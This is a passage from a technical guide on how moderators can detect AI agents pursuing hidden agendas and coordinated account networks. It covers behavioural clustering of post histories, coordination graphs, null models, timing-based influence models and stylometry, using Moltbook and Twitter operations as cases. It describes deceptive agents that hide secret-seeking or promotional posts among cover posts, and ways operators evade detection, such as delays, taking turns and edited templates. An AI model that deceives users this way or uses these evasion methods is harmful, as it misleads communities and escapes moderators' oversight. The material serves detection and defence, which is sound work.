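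An investigator can improve the distances by comparing descriptions of each post's apparent aim instead of its text. A model could first write one sentence per post saying what its author would gain if readers followed its suggestion, and the program could then cluster those sentences. The notes in the two-stage procedure partly serve this purpose, but they are only as good as the model's judgement of single posts. In one of the tests in *Moltbook Moderation*, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged posts and comments one at a time and caught about half of the malicious agents while wrongly flagging 6% of the benign ones. GPT-5-mini may do better with a different prompt. But if the first stage misses a malicious post, the second stage receives it without a warning and, under its instructions, counts it in the account's favour.

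An operator may have an agent chat about code so that others will trust its questions. The 14 posts about code then serve the malicious agenda too, although they may be identical to posts by an honest agent. Better distances can't solve this problem, because the history alone doesn't show whether the posts are cover or a sincere interest. A moderator can usually leave the question open, since the other ten posts are enough to act on.

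### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Even with good distances, an investigator has to choose what kind of mistake a clustering method may make. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that take a table of distances between items and return groups. He proved that none of them can have all three of these properties:

- **Scale invariance.** If somebody multiplies every distance by the same number, the groups stay the same. It shouldn't matter whether distances run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.
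- **Richness.** For every possible way of grouping the items, some table of distances leads to it. The method doesn't rule out, say, five agendas in advance.
- **Consistency.** If items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

To see why the three properties conflict, suppose a method has all of them. By richness, there is a table of distances, A, for which the method puts every post in its own group. Take any table, B, and multiply its distances by a number large enough that each exceeds the corresponding distance in A. By scale invariance, the enlarged table gives the same groups as B. Every distance in A is between two different groups, so the enlarged table is also A with its groups moved further apart. By consistency, it must give the same groups as A, with every post alone. B could have been any table, so the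 method always leaves every post alone, which contradicts richness.

Kleinberg also proved that a method with scale invariance and consistency can never return both a grouping and a finer version of it, even from different tables of distances. The limit therefore affects groupings an investigator might want, as well as the useless one of 24 single posts. If the method returns the groups of 18 and 6 for one table, no table will make it split the 18 into the coding talk and the secret-seeking posts and leave the other six together.

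In practice, people give up one of the three properties, often without noticing. A simple method keeps joining the closest posts until a stopping rule applies, and the choice of rule decides which property the method loses.

| Stopping rule | Property lost | Consequence for an account's history |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at three groups | Richness | An account with one agenda gets three |
| Stop when the next posts to join are more than 0.4 apart | Scale invariance | A new embedding model with larger distances produces more agendas |
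| Stop when they are further apart than a quarter of the largest distance | Consistency | If one unrelated post moves further away, two agendas can merge |

Consistency is the property people dispute most. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*. Suppose a method has put 18 posts in one group, and all the distances between them then shrink, so that 14 posts form one tight cluster and the other four form another. A consistent method must still keep all 18 in one group, even though anyone looking at the distances would now see two.

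They show that the conflict disappears if a method may return groups within groups and the three properties are adapted to such hierarchies. A hierarchy could keep the 18 posts on deployment and coding together and also mark the four secret-seeking posts as a subgroup. Other researchers have changed the properties themselves. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) proves that the conflict also arises when distances exist only between linked items, and proposes a different form of consistency.

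A hierarchy suits this problem well because a moderator can begin with the broad groups and look inside any that seem odd. But somebody still has to decide which level corresponds to an agenda. Kuroda and colleagues also find that infinitely many hierarchical methods have the required properties, and their results can differ in detail. They all produce the groups that are sufficiently well separated, but the secret-seeking posts are not well separated from the coding talk if the distances reflect subject.

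The theorem shows that "find the natural groups" is an incomplete instruction, though it doesn't apply directly to a language model that reads the posts, since the model doesn't work from a table of distances. The investigator has to say what counts as one agenda. Promoting a wallet and promoting the exchange that owns it could be one agenda or two, depending on whether the moderator is trying to remove posts or identify a client.

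### Agendas that a model invents or overlooks

A language model can use clues about purpose that distances between embeddings don't capture, but the second-stage prompt encourages it to find a pattern. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert in detecting agents with hidden agendas and asks for one or more clusters. The model has no way to answer that the posts have nothing in common, though it may label every cluster benign. If a member discussed databases in March and bought a wallet in April, the model can easily describe a warm-up period followed by a shift of agenda, which the instructions count as strong evidence of malice.

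A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence, because a capable model can write one for almost any history. The investigator needs to know how often the model reports a malicious cluster in histories known to be innocent. Al-Lawati and colleagues do not give this rate for the second stage.

Fixed lists of intents cause the opposite mistake. The printed second-stage prompt lists five types: inform, socialise, self-present, persuade and deceive. The Zurich accounts on r/changemyview would fit "persuade" and "deceive", but so would many other accounts, and a moderator couldn't tell from either label that a university was experimenting on the forum. With a narrower list, the model has to assign a new aim to the closest intent on the list, a limit that Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge in the system that questions agents.

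The guessed system prompt is a good remedy because the model can describe an aim that isn't on the list. An investigator can also add "other" to the list and read everything the model puts there. But free descriptions are harder to count and compare. Two runs may describe the same agenda as "raise awareness of a wallet" and "direct traffic to a financial product", and someone has to decide whether the descriptions match.

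### How well models read long histories

A model can easily read 24 posts, but an active agent can write thousands. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 100 tokens per post, 128,000 tokens is about 1,300 posts. At that length, the comments from the Moltbook account with 8,337 comments would take up more than six times as many tokens.

No published test measures whether models can find hidden agendas in histories of this length. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest. One half of the benchmark strings together short texts that are easy to classify, each with a date and a user ID. Models then answer questions such as which label was most common, how the labels differed between users, and whether a label became more frequent after a certain date. Sorting a history into agendas similarly requires a model to label each post, count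 the labels and detect changes over time.

Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. They struggled to find the relevant items and combine them. Labelling was not the cause, since the researchers had chosen texts that models classify well. More reasoning did not reliably help. A higher reasoning setting for GPT-5-nano made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 often used up its token allowance before answering, and it gave no answer in 56% of 2,400 reasoning traces.

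The models in these tests mostly date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Researchers can check a model's counts against exact answers. But if a model loses track of a few posts while looking for an agenda, the result can still read well, and nobody will notice that the posts are missing.

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports a similar result for real people's histories. The study covered 66 users, each with more than 128,000 tokens of history, and gave models between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens of each user's records. Longer inputs did not consistently improve the models' performance. Giving one model, Qwen3-235B, either a summary of the history or only the parts most relevant to the task produced modest gains. The paper attributes the limited gains partly to summaries that leave out important details and to a search that relies on similar meaning. Both problems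 would be worse for hidden agendas, because a summary would leave out four unremarkable questions, and a search for posts with similar meaning would return the coding talk around them.

The obvious remedy is to have the model judge each post separately and use ordinary code to count the results. Bertsch and colleagues note that this could in theory solve the half of their benchmark made of separate short texts. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to the same data. It keeps running statistics in a fixed amount of memory so that a model can reason from those instead of the full record.

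The first stage of the Moltbook procedure works post by post, but the second processes the whole list of notes, which at two or three sentences each may be as long as the posts they describe. For long histories, an investigator could have the model propose agendas from several samples of about 100 posts, merge the proposals that match, and then check every post against each proposed agenda separately. The last step is slow, but it makes a rare agenda less likely to get lost among the cover posts. An agenda could still go unnoticed if no sample contains more than one of its posts.

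### Checking the clusters

Because no accuracy figures exist, an investigator who uses a procedure like this has to measure its errors. The easiest check is to run it several times on the same history and record how often each pair of posts ends up in the same cluster. If the four secret-seeking posts are together in 19 of 20 runs, the cluster doesn't depend on luck, but if they are together in only six, a moderator shouldn't act on it. Even a stable cluster can be wrong, because a program that groups posts by subject rather than agenda will make the same mistake every time.

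Shuffling the order of the posts tests whether the model is using time properly. Clusters based on the posts' purpose should stay the same after a shuffle, but a claim that the account behaved well for three weeks and then changed should disappear. If the model still reports a warm-up period when the dates are random, it is repeating a common pattern rather than using the account's history. Clustering programs can depend on order too. Kuroda and colleagues prove that any method that always merges exactly two groups at a time must sometimes give different results when someone only relabels the items, because it has to break ties.

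The investigator can estimate false alarms by running the procedure on histories of members known to be honest, including some who changed jobs or took up a hobby. A harder test combines posts from several honest members into one artificial history. This history will contain separate subjects and styles, and perhaps an abrupt change, but no hidden agenda, so any cluster the model flags as malicious is a false alarm.

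An investigator can measure recall by planting agendas in an honest member's history. The investigator inserts posts from an agent with a known system prompt, perhaps ten at first, then six, four and two, to see how few posts an agenda can have before the procedure misses it. The investigator can also compare the guessed system prompt with the real one. The synthetic agents of Al-Lawati and colleagues would be a convenient source of these posts.

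But the inserted posts may stand out because of their style. The investigator can test for this by inserting the same number of harmless posts, written by the same model, into other copies of the history. If the procedure finds a malicious cluster about as often in those copies, it is detecting the change of author.

People should also sort some histories without seeing the model's answer. The human checkers in the Moltbook study reviewed labels and explanations that a model had already written, and a persuasive explanation can make a doubtful label seem right. If two people working separately agree with each other no more than either agrees with the model, the model may be about as good as the task allows. If the two people often disagree with each other, "agenda" needs a clearer definition before anyone can measure the model's accuracy.

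The most demanding check is to predict posts that the model wasn't given. The investigator has the model guess the account's aims from the first half of its history. A second model, given only that guess, then marks the posts that fit it, both in the second half and in the histories of other members who discuss the same subjects. Suppose the guess is "gets people to reveal how they store their keys", and it fits six of the account's 120 remaining posts but only 1% of the other members' posts. If posts were independent, an ordinary member would have six or more fitting posts out of 120 about once in 700 cases. Someone with a sincere interest in key storage would have that many much more often, so the investigator still has to read the six posts.

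Comparing the account with other members is essential because predictions of what people will do next are usually poor. In *HORIZON* (2026), models read long user histories and described what each person would be interested in later, but a large share of the catalogue items that matched their descriptions were irrelevant. The models were small and were predicting ordinary tastes, but a guessed agenda will also miss most of an account's future posts if most of them are cover. It only has to fit the account clearly better than it fits other members. It is also useful to compare the guessed agenda with a dull description such as "talks about deployment", because the agenda adds nothing if that description predicts the hidden posts just as well.

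## Linking accounts that pursue the same agenda

If an investigator finds six posts promoting a cryptocurrency wallet in one account's history, other accounts may be promoting it too. An operator with forty accounts may need only one or two such posts from each, which is too few to form a behavioural cluster in any single history, so the investigator has to compare accounts to find the campaign.

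Most methods link accounts by building a coordination network, a graph whose nodes are accounts and whose links join accounts whose similarity in behavior exceeds a set threshold. They assume that independent people behave somewhat differently, so a surprising similarity suggests a connection. A link is evidence only of coordination, and fans and activists also coordinate, so further checks are needed to show that a group hides who controls it.

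### Building a coordination network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general procedure that much later work builds on:

1. Choose a trace, meaning a kind of behaviour that independent accounts rarely share. Examples are linking to the same pages, reposting the same posts, using the same hashtags in the same order, posting at the same times and writing similar text.
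2. Drop accounts with too little activity to compare.
3. Make a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, such as a link, and count how often each account used it.
4. Give rare items more weight.
5. Calculate how similar each pair of rows is.
6. Remove the links below a threshold and read off the groups of accounts that are still connected.

Suppose a hiking forum has 1,000 accounts, and three of them have shared five links. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) weights each link by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts (here 1,000) and n is the number that shared the link.

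| Link | Accounts that shared it | Weight | Ben | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 500 | 1.1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Trail map | 200 | 1.8 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Mountain rescue appeal | 100 | 2.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Review blog | 5 | 5.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boot shop | 4 | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The investigator multiplies each count by its weight and compares two accounts, x and y, by cosine similarity:

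similarity = Σ xⱼyⱼ / (√Σxⱼ² × √Σyⱼ²)

The cosine similarity between two accounts is 1 if they share the same links in the same proportions and 0 if they have no links in common. For Ben and Carla, it is 155.1/(13.5 × 12.5), or 0.92.

| Pair | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ben and Carla | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Ben and Dan | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Carla and Dan | 0.37 | 0.11 |

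Without weights, Ben and Dan are the closest pair, because both often share a forecast that half the forum shares. Weighting makes Ben and Carla the closest pair instead, because both link to two pages that hardly anyone else links to. A threshold of 0.8 leaves only the connection between Ben and Carla, who form a group of two. They may work for the boot shop, or both live near it.

In three of their five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the 0.5% or 1% of links with the highest similarity. This threshold is strict, but it always keeps some links, even in a community where nobody coordinates. Groups can also form by chaining. If Carla resembles Eve and Eve resembles Frank, Carla and Frank end up in the same group even if they have nothing in common.

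The case studies, all on Twitter, produced varied groups. Among 2,945 accounts that posted images about the Hong Kong protests, the procedure found three large groups with 315 members in total, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. In a search for accounts that shared hashtag sequences before the 2018 American midterm elections, the largest group on one day had 404 accounts. They all posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever gun violence killed somebody, and many of those users were probably sincere.

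A search of 887,239 accounts that had tweeted about cryptocurrencies looked for those that posted in the same half-hour periods. It found groups that seemed to be inflating the price of particular coins, along with many groups of spammers and advertisers doing something else.

### Degrees of coordination

People can coordinate loosely, but a fixed threshold labels accounts as either coordinated or uncoordinated. In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) measure how tightly each group coordinates. They collected 11.3 million tweets from the month before the election and analysed the 10,782 accounts that retweeted most, which were 1% of the users but produced 44% of the retweets.

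The researchers compared accounts by the tweets they had retweeted, again giving rare ones more weight. They then applied a statistical filter that kept a link if it was unusually strong for either of the accounts it joined, so some weak links survived. Finally, they raised the similarity threshold in small steps and looked for communities at each step. A group that holds together as the threshold rises is more tightly coordinated.

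The network contained seven communities. The large Labour and Conservative communities each had a tightly coordinated core surrounded by many loosely coordinated accounts. The most coordinated community consisted of campaigners against the loan charge, a British tax measure. When links were removed from weakest to strongest, most of its members stayed in the network until about 90% of all links were gone. Campaigners for women affected by a rise in the pension age also had a tightly coordinated core. A moderator who looked only at the strongest links would therefore have found activists campaigning openly.

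Botometer's automation scores were almost unrelated to how coordinated the accounts were. This is good evidence that investigators have to test for automation and coordination separately.

### Combining several traces

A campaign whose accounts never share links won't appear in a network of shared links. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) therefore combined five traces: reposting the same tweets, sharing the same links, using the same hashtag sequences, quickly reposting the same users, and posting similar text. Its data contained 49 million tweets from accounts that Twitter had attributed to operations in six countries.

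No single trace worked for every operation. Of the accounts in the Cuban operation, 94% appeared in the network of shared reposts but only 44% in the network of shared links. For the Chinese operation, the figures were 58% and 77%. A merged network, which joins two accounts if any of the five traces links them, contained between 84% and 97% of each country's operation accounts.

Ordinary accounts also appear in the merged network, so the researchers ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality. An account's centrality is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' centralities:

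cᵢ = (1/λ) Σ cⱼ

where the sum covers the accounts linked to account i, and λ is a constant for the whole network. Two friends who share all the same links but resemble nobody else have one very strong link between them and low centrality. An account with weak links to forty others that are also linked to one another has high centrality. This suits the search for campaigns, because an operator with many accounts can keep each pair from being too similar but has more trouble keeping all of them apart.

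The merged network achieved an average AUC of 0.83. Filtering a single network by link strength gave between 0.52 and 0.72, even when the researchers used the labels to choose the best settings. Text similarity scored lowest, at 0.52, barely better than guessing. It was already a weak sign of coordination in these operations, which date from before language models could easily reword posts.

The comparison accounts make the task look easier than it is. Luceri and colleagues had every tweet from the operation accounts but at most 100 from each ordinary account. In the Cuban data, that is about 9,500 tweets per operation account and 47 per ordinary one. An account with more tweets has more chances to have something in common with other accounts, so its centrality partly reflects how much data the researchers had on it.

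### Null models

Silva and colleagues correct for differences in activity with a null model. It works like taking a list of each hashtag use, with the account in one column and the hashtag in the other, and shuffling the hashtag column. The shuffle leaves each account as active and each hashtag as popular as before, but removes any connection between particular accounts.

Repeating the full shuffle would take too much computing, so their program approximates it. For each pair, it draws hashtags at random for 100,000 pairs of artificial accounts with the same levels of activity. It then calculates a p-value, roughly the chance that independent accounts would be at least as similar as the real pair:

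p = (1 + artificial pairs at least as similar as the real pair) / (1 + 100,000)

No single similarity threshold works for both less active and more active accounts, because more active accounts are more similar by chance. In the data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. This was surprising for the less active pair (p < 0.01), but most random pairs would have been more similar than the more active pair (p > 0.9). The typical chance similarity between equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 for accounts with 500.

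For each pair of accounts, Silva and colleagues calculated p-values for shared reposts, hashtags and links, and multiplied the three. They then multiplied the results across all of an account's partners and ranked accounts by this product, treating the lowest values as most suspicious. The average AUC across nine operations was 0.75, compared with 0.63 when they used only an account's strongest piece of evidence.

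The AUC varied widely around that average. It was almost 1 for a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 for the Cuban one, but 0.60 for one Iranian operation and 0.34 for another, where ordinary accounts tended to look more suspicious than the operation's accounts. The scores cover only accounts active enough to compare, which were about half of those in the operations and 4% of the ordinary ones.

Multiplying the p-values may cause some of the failures, because an account with many partners can get a tiny product even when its evidence is weak. An account with 200 unremarkable partners, each with a p-value of 0.5, gets a product of about 10⁻⁶⁰. An account with two partners at the lowest possible p-value gets only 10⁻¹⁰, although its evidence is much stronger. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, adjusts for how many there are, so 200 values of 0.5 would not count as unusual. However,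 it assumes that the evidence is independent, and an account's partners often resemble one another.

The null model also ignores topics and dates. Two boot enthusiasts will post more of the same boot links than two random forum members would, so their p-value will be low even if they have no connection to each other. An investigator can reduce this problem by shuffling links only within the same topic and week, which compares the pair with other enthusiasts discussing the same new boot.

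### Testing fifty million pairs

Even a strict test makes many mistakes across the 50 million pairs in a community of 10,000 accounts. If the accounts are all independent and the test wrongly links one pair in 100,000, it will produce about 500 false links involving around 950 accounts, almost a tenth of the community.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false link below 5% would mean linking only pairs with p-values below one in a billion. A simulation with 100,000 artificial pairs can't produce a p-value that low, because its minimum is 1 in 100,001. Silva and colleagues don't correct for multiple comparisons, and they use their combined scores only to rank accounts, not as true p-values.

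A more practical approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false links among those the investigator keeps. If 5,000 pairs pass a cut-off of one in 100,000, and chance would account for about 500 of them, roughly 10% of the links are false. If only 600 pairs pass, most are probably false, and the investigator needs a stricter test or more data.

Requiring linked accounts to form groups also helps, but it protects against coincidental links much better than against links caused by shared interests. Random links rarely form triangles, in which three accounts are all linked to one another. With 500 random links among 10,000 accounts, a triangle would occur in about one community in 6,000. Shared interests form triangles easily because three people who love the same boots will all resemble one another.

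### Learning influence from the order of events

The methods described so far require an investigator to decide which behaviour is suspicious. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates how strongly each account's activity triggers activity by others. The method uses only account names and times, arranged in sequences that each start with a post and continue with the reposts and replies to it.

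An older model of this kind, the Hawkes process, gives the rate at which account i is expected to act at time t:

rateᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼ κ(t − tⱼ)

Here μᵢ is the account's usual rate and the sum covers earlier actions. The number αᵢⱼ is the influence of account j, which acted at time tⱼ, and κ makes that influence fade. For example, if Carla usually acts 0.2 times an hour and each post by Ben adds 0.6, her rate rises to 0.8 when he posts. If the effect halves every hour, her rate is 0.5 after one hour and 0.35 after two. The model can detect a connection when the delay between posts varies, unlike a rule that requires both accounts to post within ten minutes of each other.

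Sharma and colleagues replace the fixed formula with a neural network. At the same time, their program sorts accounts into groups to find a small one whose pattern of influence differs from the other accounts'. They tested it on 312 accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency and 1,713 ordinary accounts that had discussed the 2016 American election.

| Method, without labelled accounts | AUC |
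|---|---|
| Patterns of posts, reposts and replies | 0.54 |
| Sharing the same content | 0.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.61 |
| Hawkes process | 0.69 |
| Neural network with groups, best version | 0.94 |

The best version flagged 61% of the Russian accounts with 91% precision. The learned influence was strongest and faded fastest between pairs of Russian accounts.

The evidence for the method is weaker on data where the coordinated accounts aren't already known. Among 119,298 accounts that had tweeted about COVID-19, the program identified two suspicious groups. Twitter had suspended about 12% of the accounts in each group, compared with 7.5% of all the accounts. This difference is modest support at best, because Twitter also suspends accounts for reasons unrelated to coordination.

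*COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Campaigns and Social Media Narratives* (2021), which applies the same method, notes that influence may come from central control, collusion or merely a shared motive. The method assumes that coordinated accounts are a small minority, which could be false in a small forum that an operator has flooded with agents.

### Changes over time and across platforms

A network built from a year of posts shows which accounts were similar over the whole year, but not when they began to work together. Some research tracks how coordination changes, including a 2024 study by Tardelli and colleagues that Silva and colleagues cite. The basic approach is to build a separate network for each week or month and match its groups with those of the previous period. If twelve accounts all join a group in the same week and drop their earlier subjects, the shared date is further evidence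 of a connection. But short periods contain few posts, so accounts that promote something once a month may never share enough items in one period to be linked.

*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) looks for coordination across platforms in the months before the 2024 American election. Reposts usually stay within one platform, so connecting an account on X with one on Telegram requires a trace that exists on both, such as a link, an image or a claim. Posting at the same time on different platforms is weak evidence of coordination unless the accounts also share something rare, because time zones and news events affect every platform at once.

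### Which traces survive rewording

When a language model writes every post from scratch, some traces of coordination disappear, but others remain because the campaign needs them. The judgements in the table are based on how each trace works, since few have been tested directly on accounts that reword everything.

| Trace | After rewording | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical or similar text | Mostly disappears | Quotations and "share this" buttons |
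| Hashtag sequences | May remain if the operator chooses the hashtags | An open campaign |
| Links | Remain if the operator has a site to promote | A popular page |
| Targets, meaning the people and posts an account responds to | Remain unless the accounts take turns | A popular post |
| Timing | Remains unless the operator adds delays | Breaking news or a shared time zone |
| Narrative | Remains if the accounts have to make the same claims | A sincere shared opinion |
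| Writing style | Uncertain | People using the same language model |

In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues suggested that an operator could use GPT-2, an early language model, to paraphrase messages, but that the paraphrases would probably contain the same hashtags because these determine who sees the campaign. They did not test this, and comparing hashtags doesn't help on a forum that has none.

The targets of an account's posts, such as the threads it replies to, are more widely available. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes an existing toolkit that can link accounts that reply to the same tweet, whatever the replies contain. This method would have missed the Zurich accounts on r/changemyview, which almost never commented in the same thread. An investigator can define targets more broadly, such as "threads in which somebody asks which boots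 to buy", but honest boot enthusiasts also look for those threads.

Careless operators seem to leave traces even when the wording of their posts varies, as with the fox8 botnet and four Moltbook accounts that apparently had one controller. Shared retweets and synchronised activity distinguished the fox8 accounts from older human accounts, and timing linked the Moltbook accounts. Neither case shows whether these signals would expose an operator who disguises timing and targets.

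To compare narratives, an investigator can replace the links in the table's columns with the agendas guessed from each account's history. A model writes a short description of each behavioural cluster, and a person or a second model decides which descriptions match. Rare narratives should again count for more, because many accounts will say that the boots are comfortable, but few will make a false and specific claim, such as that the soles contain recycled fishing nets. The investigator should still check who made the claim first, because honest members repeat things they have read.

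### Linking accounts by writing style

Authorship analysis, or stylometry, compares how people write instead of what they write about. It typically measures sentence length and counts punctuation marks, short strings of letters, and common words such as "but" and "which". These habits vary between people and change little across subjects, so they can connect two accounts that never discuss the same thing.

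Searching a whole community with stylometry runs into the problem of multiple comparisons. Suppose a method recognises 80% of pairs with the same author and wrongly matches 1% of other pairs. Forty accounts run by one person form 780 pairs, of which the method finds 624. In a community of 10,000 accounts, it also produces about 500,000 false matches, so only about one match in 800 is correct. If another trace has already narrowed the search to 50 pairs, the method will produce at most one or two false matches and can be useful as confirmation.

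A more basic difficulty with AI agents is that style may identify the language model instead of the operator. Two honest members who use the same model to polish their English can develop similar writing habits, and forty agents with one operator may write very differently if their instructions describe forty different people. A fair test therefore compares two suspected agents with unrelated accounts whose posts come from the same model, if the investigator can find any. If the suspected pair is no more alike than those accounts, the similarity comes from the model.

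The instructions an operator gives its agents may leave better clues that accounts are linked than general style does. If every agent gets the same template, the agents' invented biographies may contain the same kinds of details in the same order, or the agents may all end a recommendation with a small complaint to seem balanced. These habits can survive a change of model, but an operator who notices them can remove them by editing the template.

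### Bursts of activity on Moltbook

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) provides data for studying coordination on Moltbook, a network of AI agents. The data cover the 30 days from 28 January to 26 February 2026 and include 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. They record who acted on what and when, so researchers can link agents by their targets and timing without using the text.

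Under the main rule, an "episode" occurs when at least five agents comment on or upvote the same post or comment within ten minutes. Overlapping episodes on the same target count as one. The researchers found 5,479 episodes on posts, which involved an average of 8.8 agents and lasted about four minutes. Two agents are linked if they took part in the same episode, and the link grows stronger with each additional episode they share.

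This rule finds bursts of attention, which can occur without coordination. The most popular post in the data received 2,489 direct comments. Even if they had been spread evenly over three days, the post would have received almost six every ten minutes, enough to meet the rule almost continuously. A null model would have to account for how popular each post was and how many agents were active at the time.

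System activity can also add to the count of coordinated posts. The platform's creator had 2,328 agents linked to his X account, which Mukherjee and colleagues attribute to maintenance and testing. When they excluded known system-linked activity, the number of coordinated posts in their comparison fell from 5,479 to 2,375.

They also report that posts with episodes received 506% more early engagement than similar posts without them. Much of this may follow from the definition, because a post needs quick responses from at least five agents to count as coordinated. The more interesting result is that these posts appeared 243% more often in later snapshots of Moltbook's feeds, or 105% more often without the system-linked activity. This is only an association, since a good post can attract both a burst of comments and a place in the feed.

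The researchers label suspected coordination by combining bursts of responses with Moltbook's spam flags. A post gets a positive label if the platform marked it as spam and enough agents responded to it in a short time. An agent gets a positive label if it repeatedly takes part in such bursts. These are weak labels, and nobody checked them by hand. An agent that replied to spam to warn others could get a positive label.

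The counts raise further doubts. The researchers varied the minimum number of agents and the length of the window to see how much the results depended on them:

| Minimum number of agents | Episodes within 5 minutes | Episodes within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,485 | 5,010 |
| 5 | 3,040 | 5,479 |
| 7 | 3,211 | 2,058 |

Requiring more agents per episode should generally give fewer episodes, but the count rises when the minimum goes from three agents to five in the ten-minute column and from five to seven in the five-minute column. A looser rule can merge two episodes into one, which could explain some of the increase, but the paper does not explain the pattern. It also reports an average of 4.15 agents for episodes on comments, which is impossible if each episode needs at least five. The dataset may still be useful, but researchers should recalculate the episodes from the raw events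 before relying on these totals.

### Slow coordination

A burst rule misses agents that support each other over weeks, even when it is applied perfectly. Forty agents could each recommend a wallet in a different thread on a different day, and no thread would contain five of them. An investigator can look for this long-term support by counting how often two accounts appear together over their whole histories, however far apart in time their posts are.

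The Moltbook data contains pairs that would stand out in such a count. Two agents, moltalphahk and ahmiao, replied to each other 260 times across more than 100 posts. Two others, Subtext and cybercentry, both joined the discussion on 211 posts. They were among the most active agents, with 2,204 and 1,671 comments. If each agent's comments had all been on different posts chosen at random, the two would have overlapped on about 64 posts. The overlap expected by chance is higher than that because agents gather on popular posts, so the 211 shared posts are worth investigating but are weak evidence of coordination.

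Careful operators may have their agents avoid one another, but long posting histories can reveal the avoidance. Suppose twenty suspected agents each comment in 30 of a forum's 3,000 threads. By chance, any two would meet in 0.3 threads on average, so a single pair that never meets is not evidence of coordination. But twenty agents form 190 pairs, which should produce about 57 meetings in total. If there are none, the agents are probably taking turns. Ordinary members also skip questions that have already been answered, so the investigator should compare the result with groups of twenty ordinary members who answer the same kinds of questions. The investigator also needs another trace, such as a shared narrative, to identify the suspects before running this check.

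## Checking whether a flagged group has a hidden operator

A group of accounts can pass every test for coordination without sharing an operator. Suppose twenty members of the hiking forum recommend the same boots in the same week. The manufacturer might run all twenty accounts, or the members might all have watched a video in which a popular walker praised the boots. Either would produce similar posts at similar times, so collecting more similar posts won't help an investigator tell which happened.

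Useful evidence is much more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that the accounts all link to the same shop in 90% of hired groups and 60% of fan groups. Finding such links multiplies the odds that the group is hired by only 1.5. Now suppose all twenty accounts quote the same wrong price and correct it within the same hour, although nobody has announced the mistake. If that happens in 10% of hired groups and 0.5% of fan groups, it multiplies the odds by 20.

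### Fans, activists and news events

Fans follow the same accounts, so they see a new post within minutes of one another and many share it. Activists may go further and hand out a text for supporters to copy. Open campaigners formed the most tightly coordinated community in the British election data of Nizzoli and colleagues. News has a similar effect on strangers. If a manufacturer recalls a boot, many forum members will post the same link that afternoon.

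An investigator can look for a public event that might have led the accounts to post about the same thing without an operator, and compare its date with the dates of their posts. For example, if the accounts began praising a brand of boots two days before a video about the boots appeared, the video can't have started the praise. If the video came first, it is a plausible explanation, although an operator can also time a campaign to follow such an event.

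Another check is to remove every post about the shared subject and compare the accounts again. People who love the same boots usually live in different places, post at different hours and argue about different things. If the twenty accounts still answer the same threads and fall silent on the same days, their taste in boots doesn't explain it. Finding no other similarities doesn't rule out an operator, because an operator can give each agent its own hobbies.

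### Agents with the same model or instruction file

AI agents have further reasons to behave alike. Besides sharing a language model, many run on instructions that their owners downloaded and never changed.

Moltbook gave its agents a file called SKILL.md, which suggested topics such as something the agent had "helped your human with today". *The Moltbook Illusion* traces the phrase "my human" to this file. The phrase appeared in 17.2% of content before a security breach took the platform offline. A search for unusual shared wording would have linked thousands of agents whose owners had no connection to each other.

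The same file included an instruction for agents to wait at least four hours between visits. Fixed schedules like this can synchronise agents by accident. Four hours contain 24 ten-minute windows, so two agents that each wake exactly every four hours have a 1 in 24 chance of waking in the same window. If they share a window once, they will share one every time. Among 1,000 such agents, about 20,800 of the 499,500 pairs would seem perfectly coordinated. A null model that shuffles each post's time independently would make all of these pairs look suspicious. A fairer null model shifts each agent's whole schedule by a random amount and keeps the gaps between its posts.

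Shared instructions can also look like a message spreading from agent to agent. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) tracked mentions of 47 tools and techniques across Moltbook's communities. They shuffled the dates of the mentions 1,000 times to test whether the real dates were more clustered than chance would explain. Mentions of harmless tools, such as Python, and of tools with both good and bad uses, such as automated trading, were more clustered than chance would explain. Mentions of risky techniques, such as ways to make an agent ignore its instructions, were not. Even for the clustered mentions, the researchers could not fully separate agents that copied each other from agents whose owners had given them similar prompts.

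An investigator can create new agents to test whether a shared habit comes from a common model or public instruction file. Suppose 30 of 40 suspected accounts end their recommendations with a complaint about the laces. The investigator gives the instruction file and the same threads to the model that the accounts probably use, and has it write 100 replies. If 70 of them complain about the laces, the habit comes from the model or the file. If only two do, the suspected accounts probably share a further instruction. That does not prove they have the same operator, since strangers could have downloaded the instruction from the same place. Nobody has measured how well this test works, and it depends on guessing the right model.

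### How astroturfing differs from a grassroots campaign

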